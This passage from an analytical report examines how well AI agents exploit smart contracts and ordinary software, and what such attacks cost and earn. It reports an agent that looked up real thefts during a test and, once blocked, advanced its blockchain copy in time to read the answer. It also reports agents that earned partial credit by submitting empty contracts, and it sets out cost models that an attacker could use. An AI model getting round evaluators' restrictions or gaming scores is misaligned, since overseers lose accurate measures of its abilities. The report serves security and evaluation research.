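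Some of the benchmark's answers also seem to be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset and found at least four "high severity" flaws that nobody could exploit. According to one entry, an attacker could drain deposits by making a subtraction go below zero, but the contract's programming language cancels any transaction that does this. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in how people judge AI auditing, but others can check its argument against the public code.

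Four errors out of 117 would change a detection score by at most 3.4 percentage points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores. An agent also loses credit for correctly ignoring a flaw that isn't real. The true number of errors may be higher, since OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset of the audits from after August 2025. It chose those audits because models were least likely to have seen them in training.

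Contamination is a bigger concern for the rest of the benchmark. About 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025, and several of the tested models have training data from mid-2025 or later. The agents had no internet access during the test, but they could still recall what they had learned in training. To avoid this problem, Peng and colleagues assembled 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when most of the models were already public and the rest were days from release. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that they could grade (65%), compared with 47.5% of the flaws in EVMbench. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each theft involved one flaw that an attacker had proved to be real, whereas an audit usually contains several. Still, as with SCONE-bench, the results show no sign of a collapse on unfamiliar code.

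### When the agent can look up the answer

An agent can also get answers from outside its training data. For *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, researchers at the investment firm a16z crypto gave GPT-5.4 a list of 20 Ethereum contracts that attackers had robbed by price manipulation, which means distorting a price that a contract relies on and then trading or borrowing at the false price. The agent had to find the flaw in each contract and exploit it on a copy of the chain. A profit above $100 counted as success.

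The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases, but the result was misleading. The researchers had given it access to Etherscan, a website that publishes blockchain records, so that it could read the contracts' source code. The agent also used the site to look up transactions from after the test date, found the real thefts, and based its scripts on them. When the researchers cut off this access, the agent succeeded in only two cases.

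In one case, the agent found a way to see the real attack even after the researchers had blocked the obvious route. The contract had no published source code, and the agent was making little progress. It worked out how to move its local copy of the blockchain forward in time, read the real attack, moved the copy back, and wrote a working exploit. The researchers had to restrict its access again to prevent this.

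So leaked answers accounted for four-fifths of the original successes. They seem to have helped much more than memory did. GPT-5.4 may well have seen some of the 20 thefts in training, since they came from DeFiHackLabs, but it could reproduce only two once it couldn't look them up. However, price manipulation is a difficult type of attack, so the result may not apply to simpler flaws.

Any benchmark that replays past thefts on a copied blockchain has to prevent the same kind of leak. Gervais and Zhou turned off their models' search features, and none of A1's six tools lists past transactions. Huang and colleagues allow network access only to approved addresses and withhold their transaction-tracing tool during the exploit task. These precautions matter even for thefts that happened after a model's training data ended, because an agent that didn't know the answer beforehand could still find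 it in later records during the test.

### From finding a flaw to making a profit

An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into money, so the chance of success is a product:

s = P(finds the flaw) × P(makes a profit, once found)

There is some disagreement about which step is harder for agents. The developers of EVMbench concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle, since their agents did better at exploiting flaws than at detecting them. The a16z crypto experiment points the other way. In every case where the agent failed, it had correctly identified the flaw. (It did have help, because its instructions named the contract and said that the flaw involved price manipulation.)

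The agent often failed because it misjudged how much an attack could earn. In one case, it considered each lending market separately and decided that an attack would lose money, while the real attacker had combined several markets. In another, it found the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up. When a16z crypto required a profit of $10,000, the agent sometimes abandoned attacks that had earned the real attacker over $1 million, because it calculated that they could not earn $10,000. When the requirement was $100, it tried the same strategies more persistently and succeeded more often.

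Agents did worst on the 22 recent thefts. Peng and colleagues gave five agents six hours each to exploit each case, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code and checking the state of the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several transactions failed. Others didn't understand the outside contracts involved or couldn't put together the necessary sequence of loans and trades.

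This result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where older models exploited more than half of the contracts. Bad luck can't explain the difference, because an agent that could carry out half of such thefts would fail on all 22 only about once in four million tries, if the cases were independent. Contamination is also unlikely to explain it, since both samples come from after the models' training data ended. The flaws weren't all obscure either, since all or nearly all of the agents detected six of them.

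The help the agents received seems a more likely explanation. Besides generous starting funds and information about balances, SCONE-bench gives an agent eight attempts and a tool that finds the best route to exchange one token for another. Peng and colleagues had their agents fetch the relevant information and assemble the tokens for the attack themselves, which they consider closer to real conditions. The two studies also drew on different collections of thefts, so the cases may have differed in difficulty. Separating these explanations would require running the same agents on the same thefts under both sets of conditions.

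Successes are more informative than failures for estimating an attacker's skill. An exploit that works on a copy of the blockchain proves that the agent could carry it out under those conditions, as long as it hadn't seen the answer. A failure shows only that one agent, with one set of tools, didn't manage it. A determined attacker could supply the missing tools once and then use them on every target, so relying on the score of zero to set a bond is risky. The perfect score also has limits, because Mythos Preview had help when it achieved that score on SCONE-bench, and the result doesn't show how the model would do without it.

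*EvoPoC* (2026) illustrates how much the system around the model can matter. It guides a language model with a knowledge graph, a map of relevant concepts and their relationships. Its test cases include several that A1 had attempted. The table shows the highest revenue each system obtained and the amount the real attacker took.

| Target | Real attacker | A1 | EvoPoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | $61,608 | $9,981 | $61,600 |
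| Bamboo | $50,210 | $57,555 | $205,200 |
| Bevo | $44,377 | $0 | $130,700 |

The comparison is rough because the underlying models may differ, as may the exchange rates used to convert the proceeds into dollars. These thefts are also old enough for a model to have read about them. But if the figures are approximately right, EvoPoC took about three times as much from Bevo as the thief did, and about four times as much from Bamboo. It still sometimes has trouble with the second step. On a target called Discover, it triggered the faulty exchange rate but couldn't build an attack that made money from it.

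## Can agents exploit ordinary software as well?

Agents can exploit ordinary software too, and they have improved quickly. In early 2024 the best agents managed simple attacks on small websites. By December 2026 two models had taken control of a simulated company network with serious protections, without human help, although no security team was defending it. The dollar value of such results is much harder to estimate, because breaking into a computer doesn't earn anything by itself.

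An attacker usually has to do four things to exploit ordinary software: find a flaw, prove it is real (typically by crashing the program), build a reliable exploit, and get from the first foothold to something worth taking. These are separate jobs in a browser or a company network, unlike in a smart contract, and most tests cover only one or two of them.

### The 2024 studies

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois ran three early studies, all with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the main model. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up 15 websites in a sealed environment, each with a different flaw. They didn't tell the agent the flaw, but they gave it a web browser, a way to run code and six public documents about web attacks. The agent reached its goal, such as stealing private data, on 11 of the 15 sites (73%) within five attempts of up to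 ten minutes each. Single attempts succeeded 43% of the time.

The same researchers then tested the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on 15 known flaws in real software, mostly from the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws within five attempts when it had the catalogue's descriptions. Without the descriptions, it exploited one of the 15, or 7%.

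The researchers concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, but a description of the flaw probably helped it do both. Without descriptions, the agent still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four, though five cases are too few to be sure. The agent could also search the web, so it may have used the description to look up more information.

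Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, divided the work among several agents. A planner explored the website, a manager assigned tasks, and six specialists tried particular types of attack. The team exploited 42% of 14 flaws in five attempts, about twice the rate of a single agent without descriptions of the flaws, and 18% in one attempt, about four times the single agent's rate. The flaws were public, so "zero-day" here means only that the agents had no prior information about them. The researchers also supplied whatever an attack required, such as a user account. *AutoPentest* (2025) quotes an earlier figure for the same system, 53% of 15 flaws. The two figures differ by only about two successful exploits, so percentages from such small samples are only rough estimates.

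### Finding flaws and proving them

A year later, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a much larger set of 1,507 past flaws from 188 widely used programs. The agent gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. Because the agent is told about the flaw, the test mostly measures whether it can prove the flaw exists, rather than whether it can find it. The best result came from GPT-5, which succeeded on 22% of a sample of 300 flaws.

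The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 without the descriptions, and its success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. The lower figure somewhat understates its ability to find flaws, because the agent got no credit for finding flaws other than the target. When Wang and colleagues let agents search the current versions of 431 projects for any flaw, GPT-5 found 22 unknown flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found. Including others found by accident during the benchmark, the total was 34 zero-days.

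These scores are now out of date. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the benchmarks Anthropic relied on, so they had it look for new flaws instead. They say it found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

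Outsiders can't check most of this yet, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws at the time and Anthropic was keeping the rest confidential. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let it prove later that it had them. It also hired security contractors to review 198 reports by hand, and they gave the flaw exactly the same severity as the model had in 89% of them. The agreement rate may be lower for other flaws, because Anthropic sends contractors the ones that look most severe.

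### From a crash to a working exploit

Modern software has several layers of defence that make it hard to turn a crash into control of the program. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, measures this step separately, using 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent gets the vulnerable version and the repair, so it doesn't need to find the flaw. It then tries to gain increasing control over the engine, up to running any code it chooses.

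According to Cheng and colleagues, every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only two could go on to run their own code. Mythos Preview did so on 21 of the 41, and one other model did so on two, using a private scaffold. Anthropic ran its own models in this test, and the benchmark's developers checked the transcripts.

*ExploitGym* (2026) is broader, covering 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of each flaw and a proof of concept, and has two hours to build an exploit. The standard test switches off optional defences. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and got in through a different flaw in another 69.

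The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from two months earlier.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Full control of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |
| Running its own code in V8, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, out of 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |

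The improvement in finding flaws was much smaller. In the search of open-source software, Mythos Preview caused only a few times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6. This matters for estimating what an attacker could gain, because the chance of success is now a product of four terms instead of the two for smart contracts:

s = P(finds) × P(proves) × P(exploits) × P(completes the intrusion)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone using Opus 4.6 could have collected many flaws and still had almost no working exploits. Once the third term rises from nearly zero, all of those flaws become potentially useful. A designer who tracked only the rate at which flaws were found would have missed most of the change.

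Reliability is part of the third term, since an attacker may get only one try before the victim notices. Cheng and colleagues describe a flaw where the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

The model found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it hadn't exploited any of them, because of the kernel's layered defences. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, combining two to four flaws to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases. It also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, with no human help after the initial request. The flaw let anyone on the internet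 take full control of certain servers, and the usual defences happened not to protect that piece of code.

Sceptics question how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security benchmarks, and adds that Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, improved on it only modestly. If the sceptics are right, more than one company's models have these skills, which is hardly reassuring for anyone setting a bond.

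### Completing an intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the last ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves industrial control equipment.

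In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

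Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network. The agent starts with network access, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to their networks, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones remained unknown.

AISI meant its next range, "Zero Energy", to be harder. It spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has up-to-date security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately planted route to the goal. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older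 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The agents had to do original work here. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The median successful run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

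Several things made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against harmful use.
- A mistake in the set-up let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords.
- The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to warnings.
- One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

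Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Plenty of organisations have no one watching their systems at night, so the simulation's lack of a security team is a bigger limitation for predicting attacks on banks than on small firms.

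OpenAI had already reached a similar view in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), which named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI was judging its own model against thresholds it wrote itself, so AISI's tests are better evidence of what the model can do.

AISI also tracks the rate of improvement using a large set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means nearly sixfold growth a year.

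Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend. The test can't settle this because its tasks are now too easy for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI also measured how long human experts took on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

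The most capable models come with safeguards and monitoring, which an attacker would have to get around. Open-weight models present less of an obstacle because anyone can download them and run them privately. In AISI's tests in 2025, they were six to ten months behind the best models, and the gap has since narrowed. But AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly.

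### What a break-in is worth

None of these tests produces a figure in dollars. The missing part is V(i), the value that flaw i exposes, which for ordinary software depends on who uses the program:

V(i) = sum over systems j of r(j) × w(j)

Here j ranges over the systems that run the flawed program, r(j) is the chance that the attacker reaches something valuable on system j before anyone stops them, and w(j) is what they can get for it.

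A benchmark would give an exploit the same score however well its most valuable targets are defended, but those defenses can greatly change what the exploit is worth to an attacker. For example, an exploit might work on 1,000 servers, of which 900 hold nothing the attacker can sell and 90 hold data worth $1,000 each. The last ten belong to different companies, and the attacker could extract $100,000 from each. If every attack has a 20% chance of success, the exploit is worth $218,000 on average. If the ten companies have security teams that reduce the chance to 2%, it is worth $38,000.

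The real examples vary just as much in value. The flaw that GPT-4 found on a live website in 2024 was worth almost nothing, because the site held no personal information. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash other people's machines repeatedly, which could be very expensive for the victims but earns the attacker nothing unless someone pays to cause the damage or to stop it. In Zero Energy, success meant recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. At a real company with secret research, that might be worth millions to a rival, but a thief who doesn't know any rivals might get very little for it.

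So w(j) depends on the attacker as well as on the victim. An attacker who wants to make money from an intrusion has to sell the access, sell the data, demand a ransom or use the access to move money. These involve finding buyers, negotiating and building trust among criminals, and a model that excels at analysing code isn't necessarily good at any of that. Bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, can partly substitute for a price, and BountyBench builds a test from 40 of them. But a bounty is what a defender will pay for a report, which may be far from what a thief could make.

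### Are smart-contract results a lower bound?

Xiao and colleagues argue that results on smart contracts give a "concrete lower bound" on the economic impact of agents' wider hacking abilities, because exploiting smart contracts takes similar skills to exploiting ordinary software.

Smart contracts are a small part of the world's software, so an agent that could take $4.6 million from contracts could take at least that much from software in general. In that sense, the claim hardly depends on the argument about skills.

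But the $4.6 million is simulated revenue, not realised profit, and real attackers had already exploited the same contracts. If an agent had exploited them first, it might mainly have changed who received the money, with little difference to how much the victims lost. The figure is therefore a lower bound on what the agents could take under test conditions, but not on the extra harm they would do.

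The argument about skills supports a stronger claim, that agents able to steal from smart contracts can also do serious damage elsewhere, and the evidence for this is now quite good. Mythos Preview ranked first among the models tested on smart contracts, on V8 and on ExploitGym's 898 flaws. Anthropic says it didn't train the model specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, progress in exploiting smart contracts should usually come with progress in exploiting ordinary software.

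However, this evidence only concerns s, the chance of success, not r or w. Active defence is the main reason for caution about r. A theft from a smart contract can be over in a single transaction, before anyone can react. The faster of the two Astra models typically needed more than 15 hours to get through Zero Energy, which would give a competent security team many chances to notice the attack. The lack of a price for access makes w just as uncertain, and w could be much higher than anything in the smart-contract tests because far more money and information depend on ordinary software.

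The lower bound is therefore probably true but not very informative. It comes from models that were current in late 2025, and the real figure could be ten or ten thousand times higher. It is also a total across many targets, so the designer of any one system can't use it to decide how large a bond to require. The tests on ordinary software are more useful to a designer as evidence that attackers' skills can change within months, and so as a reason to revisit the estimate of s often. The designer still has to work out what an intruder could reach and how much it would sell for.

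## What does finding an exploit cost, and when does scanning pay?

An attacker who already knows that a target has a flaw pays only for the attempts to exploit it. An attacker who doesn't know which targets have a flaw also pays to search the ones that turn out not to have one, which is usually most of the cost.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues estimated that hacking one of their test websites with an AI agent cost about $9.81, counting failed attempts, compared with as much as $80 for a human. Since 42.7% of attempts succeeded, a single attempt must have cost about $4.19. Every test site had a flaw, but when the agent tried about 50 real websites, it found a flaw in one. At the same price per attempt, finding that flaw would have cost roughly $210.

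### The October 2025 scan

The best data on the cost of searching come from Xiao and colleagues, who ran agents on private copies of 2,849 live contracts with no known flaws on 3 October 2025. They chose the contracts with a series of filters.

| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Deployed on Binance Smart Chain between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the standard format for tokens | 73,542 |
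| Traded at least once in September | about 39,000 |
| Has published source code | about 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 of liquidity | 2,849 |

These filters greatly reduced the cost. At the scan's eventual cost of $1.22 per contract, running an agent on all 9.4 million contracts would have cost about $11.5 million, and running it on every token about $90,000.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had one attempt per contract. Both found two flaws, together worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. One, worth about $2,500, was in the rewards estimator that credited its callers with new tokens. The other was in a service for launching tokens, which collected trading fees and set aside a share for each token's creator. If the creator hadn't named anyone to receive that share, anybody could claim it. A real attacker took about $1,000 this way four days after the agents found the flaw.

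GPT-5 was the cheaper model to run. Its API fees, which the provider charges for using the model through a program, came to $3,476, or $1.22 per run and $1,738 for each of the two flaws found. The exploits brought in an average of $1,847 each, leaving $109 per exploit after fees and $218 for the whole scan.

That profit depends heavily on the date. If the rewards flaw had yielded $19,000, as it would have in June, the same two finds would have made nearly $17,000 after fees.

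### The break-even value

Scanning pays when the expected gain from a contract exceeds the cost of running the agent on it. The exploit value at which the two are equal is

break-even value = cost per run / (incidence rate × success rate)

The incidence rate is the share of scanned contracts with an exploitable flaw, and the success rate is the chance that the agent exploits a flaw when there is one. A scan of unknown contracts measures only their product, because nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed. Here the product is 2 / 2,849, or about 0.07%, which gives

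$1.22 / 0.000702 = $1,738

The average exploit was worth only 6% more than the cost per find, so an attacker who kept less than 94% of the proceeds would have lost money.

By the same formula, some of the contracts scanned weren't worth the fee. If a flaw in a contract could yield only $1,000, scanning it would return about 70 cents on average and cost $1.22. A higher minimum for liquidity would have excluded such contracts, although liquidity is an imperfect guide to value. The flaw in the token-launching service, for example, exposed accumulated fees.

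### How little two finds can tell us

The $1,738 looks precise but rests on only two finds. If flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, the number of finds in a scan follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A scan that expects λ finds will produce exactly n of them with probability

e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!

With two finds, the 95% confidence interval for λ, the expected number of finds, runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing the $3,476 in fees by each end gives a cost per find between about $480 and $14,400.

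The average revenue of $1,847 is well inside that range, so the scan can't show whether this kind of search is profitable in the long run. At that average, the scan needed 1.88 finds in 2,849 contracts to cover its fees, and it made two. With only the rewards flaw, it would have lost nearly $1,000. Sonnet 4.5 also found two flaws, which makes it less likely that GPT-5 was just lucky, but the number of flawed contracts in the sample could still have been a matter of luck.

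Estimating the find rate to within about 20% would take around 100 finds. At the observed rate, a researcher would have to scan some 142,000 contracts, which would cost about $174,000. Only 2,849 contracts from six months of activity on this blockchain passed the filters, so the researcher would need older contracts, other blockchains or looser filters, any of which could change the rate.

Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible. It shows that an agent can find new flaws worth about as much as its fees. They also call their costs a rough upper bound, because an attacker could choose targets more carefully. That is reasonable as far as their filters go, but the true cost per find could still be several times higher than the reported cost, which may be low by chance.

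### A1's profit model

Gervais and Zhou had already built a more detailed model for their agent, A1. It gives the expected profit from analysing one contract:

profit = ρ × P × S × R − C

- ρ is the incidence rate, which they vary from 0.1% to 1%.
- P is the chance that the agent finishes before the attack window closes. They estimated it by drawing 100,000 random pairs of a run time and a window, using the windows of 19 past thefts. If the agent starts as soon as the flaw appears, P is between 86% and 89%.
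- S is the success rate on flawed contracts, such as 54% for o3-pro.
- R is the average revenue, capped at $20,000. Without the cap, A1's 26 successes would average about $359,000, almost entirely because of Uranium, and nearly any scan would look profitable.
- C is the cost, made up of the 95th percentile of the model's fees plus $3 for infrastructure.

The main addition to the break-even formula is P, which makes delay expensive. For o3-pro, P × S falls from 46.5% with immediate detection to 21.0% after a week, so the delay costs a little more than half the expected revenue. Gervais and Zhou report a larger drop in the chance of success, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range is P alone and the second is P × S.

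The paper also contradicts itself on how common flaws have to be. In the text, Gervais and Zhou write that o3-pro stays profitable with delays of up to 30 days at an incidence rate of 0.1%. In a figure caption, they put the rate at 0.6%. Their other numbers support the caption. After only seven days, a rate of 0.1% gives expected revenue of at most

0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000 = $4.20

The cost is at least $6, and a longer delay can only make things worse. (They use $3 as o3-pro's 95th-percentile fee in a separate calculation, the source of their thresholds of $6,000 for attackers and $60,000 for defenders, even though its average fee was $3.59.)

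Gervais and Zhou's token counts are also probably too high by a factor of a thousand. Tokens here are the short fragments of text that providers charge for, not cryptocurrency. Gervais and Zhou report an average of 74 million tokens per o3-pro run, which would have cost at least $1,480 at the prices they list. Their step-by-step breakdown adds up to about 74,000 tokens, which does come to $3.59, so the dollar figures are the ones to use.

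The table applies the break-even formula to A1's models, assuming an incidence rate of 0.1%, average fees and an immediate start.

| Model | Fee per run | P × S | Break-even value, fees only | Break-even value with $3 overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 46.5% | $7,700 | $14,200 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 38.1% | $900 | $8,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 22.2% | $2,500 | $16,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.10 | 14.8% | $700 | $20,900 |
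| Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 16.0% | $200 | $18,900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 13.6% | $200 | $22,300 |

The two cheapest models are the best buy on fees alone, but adding $3 of overhead to each run largely reverses the ranking, because a model that usually fails wastes the overhead on most runs. The $3 is an assumption, and it makes up almost the entire cost of the cheap models. Which model an attacker should use, and how small an exploit is worth looking for, therefore depend mostly on the real overhead, which nobody has measured.

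### What makes scanning cheaper

Better models lower the break-even value because fewer of their runs fail. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, while every other model missed at least one. But this effect is limited because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the cost per run stays the same, a model that already exploits half of the flaws it encounters can at most halve its break-even value by improving.

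The cost per run can also fall. Xiao and colleagues report in their text that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models. In a figure caption, they give a fall of 65.8% from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, in just under six months. The difference is minor, as an attacker would get 3.4 times as many exploits from the same number of tokens on one figure and 2.9 times on the other. (The caption's "22% every generation" seems to be 65.8% divided by three. The compound rate is about 30%.)

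But both figures cover only successful exploits. In the October scan, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing, and those runs accounted for almost all of the fees. An agent that needs a third of the tokens to reach a working exploit saves almost nothing in such a scan unless it also stops sooner on contracts without flaws. The 3.4-fold gain therefore applies to an attacker who already knows which contracts are flawed, but may not apply to one who is still searching for them.

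An attacker searching for targets could save more by using a cheap first scan to choose which contracts to try to exploit. Several 2026 studies of defensive tools suggest what each step might cost. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) describes a detector built on a small model, GPT-5-nano, that checked 359 contracts for at most $23.70, or under 7 cents each, after about $50 of training. *LogicScan* (2026) reports an average cost of 8 cents per thousand lines of code. *V2E* (Zhang, 2026) reports that checking whether a suspected flaw is real took an average of 17.5 minutes and cost 71 cents, mostly for rewriting the test exploit.

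If the first pass flagged 10% of contracts, the combined cost would be

$0.066 + 0.10 × $0.71 = $0.137 per contract

That is about a ninth of $1.22. The break-even value would fall from $1,738 to about $200 if the two stages caught everything GPT-5 did, or $390 if they caught half. These estimates are rough, because the tools were tested on different contracts and I assumed the 10%. When about one contract in a thousand has a flaw, the cost depends mainly on how often the first pass raises a false alarm.

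Larger targets cost more to scan. According to *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), auditing a typical 10,000-line project with existing agents costs $15 to $50 in API fees. The $1.22 figure is an average for recently launched tokens and shouldn't be applied to a big lending platform.

Defenders can raise the break-even value by making agents fail more often. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) tests a defence that keeps a contract's working source code public but makes it harder for language models to analyse. In the main test of 341 contracts, the number a GPT model got at least partly right fell from 164 to 19. If the cost per run stayed the same, the break-even value would rise more than eightfold. A GLM model's count fell less, from 187 to 100, so an attacker could offset part of this effect by switching models.

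### Prices and token use in 2026

Newer models have mostly used more tokens per task. In *EvoPoC*, GPT-5 used about 115,000 tokens per target and GPT-5.2 about 151,000. GPT-5.2 exploited more of the 88 targets (76 compared with 69) but used about 20% more tokens per success. In Huang and colleagues' exploit task, Claude Opus 4.7 read 3.8 million tokens per case, up from 2.7 million for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 read 2.1 million, up from 1.2 million for GPT-5.2. Most of this was text that the provider had already processed and stored, which usually costs much less than new text. The fall in token use that Xiao and colleagues measured in 2025 therefore doesn't look like a general trend.

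The table shows what a scan the size of October's would cost with each of these models. The last column shows how many flaws each model would have to find to match GPT-5's cost of $1,738 per flaw.

| Model | Fee per case | Average share of the real attacker's profit | Fees for 2,849 contracts | Finds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.34 | 17.5% | $969 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | 36.6% | $1,054 | 0.6 |
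| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | 43.7% | $6,809 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.51 | 37.4% | $10,000 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% | $12,678 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% | $42,507 | 24.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best evidence that a given level of skill is getting cheaper. It did almost as well as Opus 4.6, a leading model from February 2026, for about a tenth of the cost. The most capable models did not get cheaper to run. To break even, an attacker would need to find more flaws than with GPT-5, or more valuable ones. At the same value per flaw, the attacker would need about twice as many with GPT-5.5 and nearly four times as many with Opus 4.7.

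These fees are only a rough guide to the cost of a real scan, because the agents knew which function was faulty. They didn't know this in the detection task, which cost 5 cents per case with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.30 with GPT-5.5, but they also didn't have to write an exploit. Repeating the October scan with 2026 models would be the most direct way to find out whether their higher success rates justify their fees, but nobody has reported doing so.

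Attackers can also partly choose how much a run costs. *Beyond Success Rate* tests recent models under different spending limits and finds that their success rate on offensive security tasks rises steadily with spending. Spending less per run can therefore raise the break-even value if the success rate falls by a larger proportion than the cost.

### Costs outside the API bill

None of these figures include the labour of building the agent, choosing targets, keeping the system running and checking the results. Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that their economic analysis omits hardware and human triage, and the $109 net profit per exploit in the October scan subtracts only API fees.

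An early version of Huang and colleagues' test gave partial credit for code that compiled, and agents learned to collect it by submitting empty contracts. An attacker building a similar system would also have to pay for failed designs like this before finding anything. The researchers ran their main tests with the models' safety filters switched off where they could. An attacker would have to get around those filters or use a model without them, and either could raise the cost or lower the success rate.

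Many of these are fixed costs, which an attacker can spread over many runs. With a fixed cost F and N contracts scanned,

break-even value = (cost per run + F / N) / (incidence rate × success rate)

If building the system costs $5,000, which is not much for skilled labour, spreading that cost over 2,849 contracts adds $1.76 to each run. The break-even value rises from $1,738 to about $4,240, more than twice what the average exploit in the scan was worth. Spreading the cost over 100,000 contracts adds only 5 cents to each run, and the break-even value is about $1,810. Development therefore adds little to the cost of each run in a large scan, but an attacker can scan at that scale only if they can find enough contracts worth scanning.

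## What do more compute, more attempts and better tools add?

An attacker can try to raise an agent's success rate, s(a,i) in the profit formula, without changing the model. They can let each run last longer, run the agent again after a failure, or improve the scaffold with knowledge, tools or extra agents. Most tests fix these at modest levels. For example, A1 could run five scripts per attempt, and SCONE-bench stops after 60 minutes. In the experiments so far, longer runs and added knowledge have often helped a lot, while repeated runs have added less than they would if each run's outcome were independent.

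### Repeated runs

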